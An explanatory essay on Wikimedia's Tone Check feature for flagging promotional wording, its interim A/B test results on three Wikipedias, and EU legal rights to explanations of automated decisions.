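Tone Check advises people on wording while they are still writing. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Research & Design* task for a related feature cites a 2024 analysis of English Wikipedia as motivation. Of the edits in which newer volunteers added content, 56% contained "peacock words", Wikipedia's name for promotional terms. Other editors reverted 22% of these edits. Edits with peacock words were 46.7% more likely to be reverted than those without, which implies that about 15% of the latter were reverted.

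Removing the words might not close that gap of seven percentage points. Someone who calls a company "iconic" may also have copied the text from its website or cited only its press releases, and patrollers would still have reason to revert the edit after she deleted the adjective. An experiment can measure how much difference the wording makes.

When the language model behind Tone Check detects promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language, a card prompts the writer to consider revising the tone. She can change the text or decline and give a reason. The default threshold in the Wikimedia Foundation's source code, *ToneCheck.js*, is 0.8.

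Pointing to the offending words isn't always possible. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[SPIKE] Investigate how to highlight a pure deletion* discusses a paragraph that says a musician has won many awards but is considered mediocre by some people. If an editor deletes the criticism, the remaining text may trigger the check, but there is no new word to highlight. It might be sensible to restore the deleted sentence, but the advice to "revise the tone" doesn't suggest that.

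The card must also allow for the model's mistakes. In adversarial testing, volunteers identified ways the feature could go wrong, and the team then changed the card to show more clearly how uncertain the feature is, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Tone Check* task. This matters more for newcomers than for patrollers, since a newcomer may not know the policy well enough to reject bad advice.

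#### Advice that helps people hide bias

Some experienced editors feared that the advice would help people hide biased writing. In a June 2025 call with about 15 volunteers from English Wikipedia, summarised in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Editing team/Community Conversations*, they worried that a person paid to promote a company could reword her text until the card disappeared. She would learn to avoid obvious words such as "iconic" and write something equally biased that neither the model nor a patroller would detect. Patrollers would also lose a useful warning sign, because blatant praise often leads them to investigate an editor's motives.

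Ideas recorded after the call included limiting how often Tone Check can appear in one edit and showing volunteers the words the model had detected, with its confidence. Patrollers also wanted to see what the person had first written, since an edit that began as an advertisement deserves a closer look. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Enable volunteers to see the text that prompted Tone Check* (2025) records this request, along with a commenter's objection that someone might paste a password into the editor by mistake and delete it before saving. If the software stored any text that triggered the check, other people could later read the password.

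The patrollers' request is reasonable, but the explanation they want is made up of words the writer chose not to publish. A public tag on edits that triggered the check would show patrollers where to look without revealing the earlier draft. But it would also cast suspicion on honest newcomers who followed the advice.

#### The experiment

In September 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation began testing Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Its *Deploy config change to start the Tone Check A/B Test* assigns half of the people editing articles on each wiki to a group with the check and half to a group without it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) gives interim results for 8 to 22 September.

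| Measure | Interim result |
|---|---|
| Published edits with new content that triggered the check | 125 of 1,377 (9%) |
| Edits completed | 66.7% with the check, 68.3% of eligible edits without it |
| Published edits in which the writer dismissed at least one check | 57% (64% on desktop, 39% on mobile) |
| Change in revert rate, desktop | 5.3% lower than eligible edits without the check |
| Change in revert rate, mobile | 19% lower than eligible edits without the check |

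These early figures are compatible with a small benefit or with none. The other percentages imply that only about 20 to 35 of the 125 edits came from mobile devices, so a few more or fewer reverts could produce or erase the 19% difference. The Foundation warned that many of the findings needed more data.

It also reported that people who revised their text had their edits reverted about half as often as people in the comparison group. This doesn't show that revising halves the risk, because writers chose whether to follow the advice, and those who did were probably more willing to respect Wikipedia's rules in other ways too. The fair comparison is between everyone who saw the card and everyone who would have seen it but wasn't shown it, whatever they did next.

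Even a clear fall in reverts would not settle the volunteers' main worry, because people could be writing more neutrally or just hiding their bias better. The Wikimedia Foundation recognised part of this problem in a task on measuring tone, noting that without a separate measure the team could say only that reverts had become more or less likely. If the team measured tone with the model behind the card, an edit that fooled the model would count as a success. Experienced editors could provide a better measure by judging a sample of edits from both groups without knowing which group each edit came from.

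The Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* lists five possible outcomes, and the team had decided in advance how it would respond to each. It would move directly to a wider launch only if there was an increase in edits that were free of biased language and not reverted within 48 hours. It would pause the plans if completed edits fell by 20% or more. After the final analysis, the Wikimedia Foundation planned to turn the check on by default for newcomers and other less experienced editors on the three wikis in the week of 23 March 2026. The task list in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Create way for volunteers to review and offer feedback about Tone Check* shows that launch as complete and the launch on all wikis as still open.

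### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives some affected people a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to know.

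The company that assesses a person must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of her personal data it used and how they led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

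This right is meant to let people challenge automated decisions, and explaining enough for a challenge is easier than telling people how to obtain a better decision. If the company recorded the woman's income as €20,000 when it was €40,000, she needs to know only that income mattered and which figure the company used. She can then have the record corrected and ask for a new score. Advice on how to raise her income would depend on the causal knowledge described above, and the ruling doesn't require such advice.

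Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask the organisation that uses a system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the court's ruling, which concerned fully automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee makes with the system's help.

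The start date of this right is less clear. The Act originally set it as 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the third annex. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading the original date may still apply to it. But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so a person who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could expect a dispute about whether it applied.

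When a patroller reverts a newcomer's edit, the newcomer probably has neither right, because losing an edit rarely has legal or similarly serious effects. To find out what to change, she has to rely on the edit summary or ask the patroller.
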